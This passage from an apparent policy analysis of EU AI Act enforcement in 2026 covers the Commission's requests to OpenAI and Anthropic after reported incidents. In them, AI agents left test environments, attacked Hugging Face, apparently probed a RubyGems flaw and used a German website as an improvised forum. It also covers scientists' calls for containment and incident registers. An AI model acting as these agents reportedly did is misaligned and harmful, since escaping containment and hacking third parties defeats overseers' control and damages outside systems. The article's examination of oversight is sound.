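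OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission, whose spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification and spoke of good cooperation. Eight days later, officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before they went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That may be true of the Parliament, but not of the Commission if the officials are right.

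However, OpenAI did not report everything. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported another case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

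Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a breach of the EU's rules, but according to the article, the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had no duty to report what happened at RubyGems if its account is correct. But if the researchers are right, the agents had attempted an attack two months before the one on Hugging Face, and an early report could have given the AI Office a reason to ask how OpenAI was containing them.

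### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, in two sets, within a month of gaining its powers. News reports have sometimes combined the two sets. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Wright's earlier report dates those about security to 24 August.

The AI Office asked more than 30 companies to supply detailed summaries of the content they used for training and to explain how they complied with copyright law. The companies had neither published such summaries nor taken part in the Office's informal talks.

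The Office sent its safety questions to the developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. Constantin adds that the security questions included whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

At first the Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that the requests did not cover every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to the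 Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after the news about RubyGems. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves.

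On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the first requests and that the Office was analysing their replies. She said the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, she said, and companies sometimes did not seem to know what their agents were doing.

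In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies. That was true in the ordinary sense of the word, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a corrective measure or a finding that either company had broken the rules.

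This is a mixed answer to the July letter. The Commission used its power to request information quickly and concentrated its safety questions on leading developers, as Touzet had recommended, but it had not yet shown that it would impose a penalty. Four months is a short time for a case that depends on an untested exemption, and a fine that the courts later annulled would weaken the AI Office more than a delay would. But companies are releasing new models in the meantime, and the lessons of July are most useful before the next one comes out.

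### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems with hacking abilities. It would set standards for containing such systems, keep a register of significant security incidents, and eventually make the register public. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories also wanted developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) at first, and under independent oversight. They said developers should adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments to agree on the new body.

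The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had recently signed a White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement. EU law is binding, but it only partly covers the scientists' requests.

| Request in October 2026 | What the EU rules contain |
|---|---|
| Common containment standards | Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. The code has measures against models copying themselves out, but companies can choose alternatives |
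| Air-gapping of frontier models at first | No such requirement |
| Independent oversight of models during this period | The code requires outside evaluators before release, with exceptions. The AI Office can test models, but companies don't have to wait for it |
| A register of significant incidents, eventually public | Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require it to publish them |
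| An international body | The Commission supervises only models on the EU market |

Four days before the letter, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. This is a reasonable view of the Commission's powers once it knows of a danger, since it can demand information, test a model and take it off the market. But the Commission must find out about the danger in time to use these powers, and in November she acknowledged that it had learned of some incidents from the press. The unresolved exemption for research is another difficulty, because the summer's incidents happened during tests.

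She also told the German news agency dpa that companies' warnings about human extinction might be part of their marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it. Under the Act, the company is the first to decide whether its system is too dangerous to release. The scientists' proposal would apply earlier, while the model is still in the laboratory, where the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay.

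For an international body to work, governments would have to agree to create it, and the countries with the leading companies would have to let it in. Until 11 October, the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving even Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The AI Act already exists and applies to any company that wants to sell in Europe. But the two approaches are compatible, and common containment standards would let the AI Office judge test environments against something firmer than each company's own judgement.

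LeCun, who had opposed strict rules in 2023, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk from AI. He may well be right about the cause, since a better-built test environment might have held the agents. His argument is better suited to disputing that the break-in is evidence that human extinction is near. It is a weak reason to reject the letter's main proposals, because engineers in other industries use containment standards and incident registers to prevent such failures.

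A month later, LeCun and 58 other entrepreneurs and scientists signed a different appeal to European leaders. The signatories included Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter, who had supported LAION's letter in 2023. The group asked for a large AI budget from 2028 and for binding cuts to red tape that would go beyond the Digital Omnibus, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).
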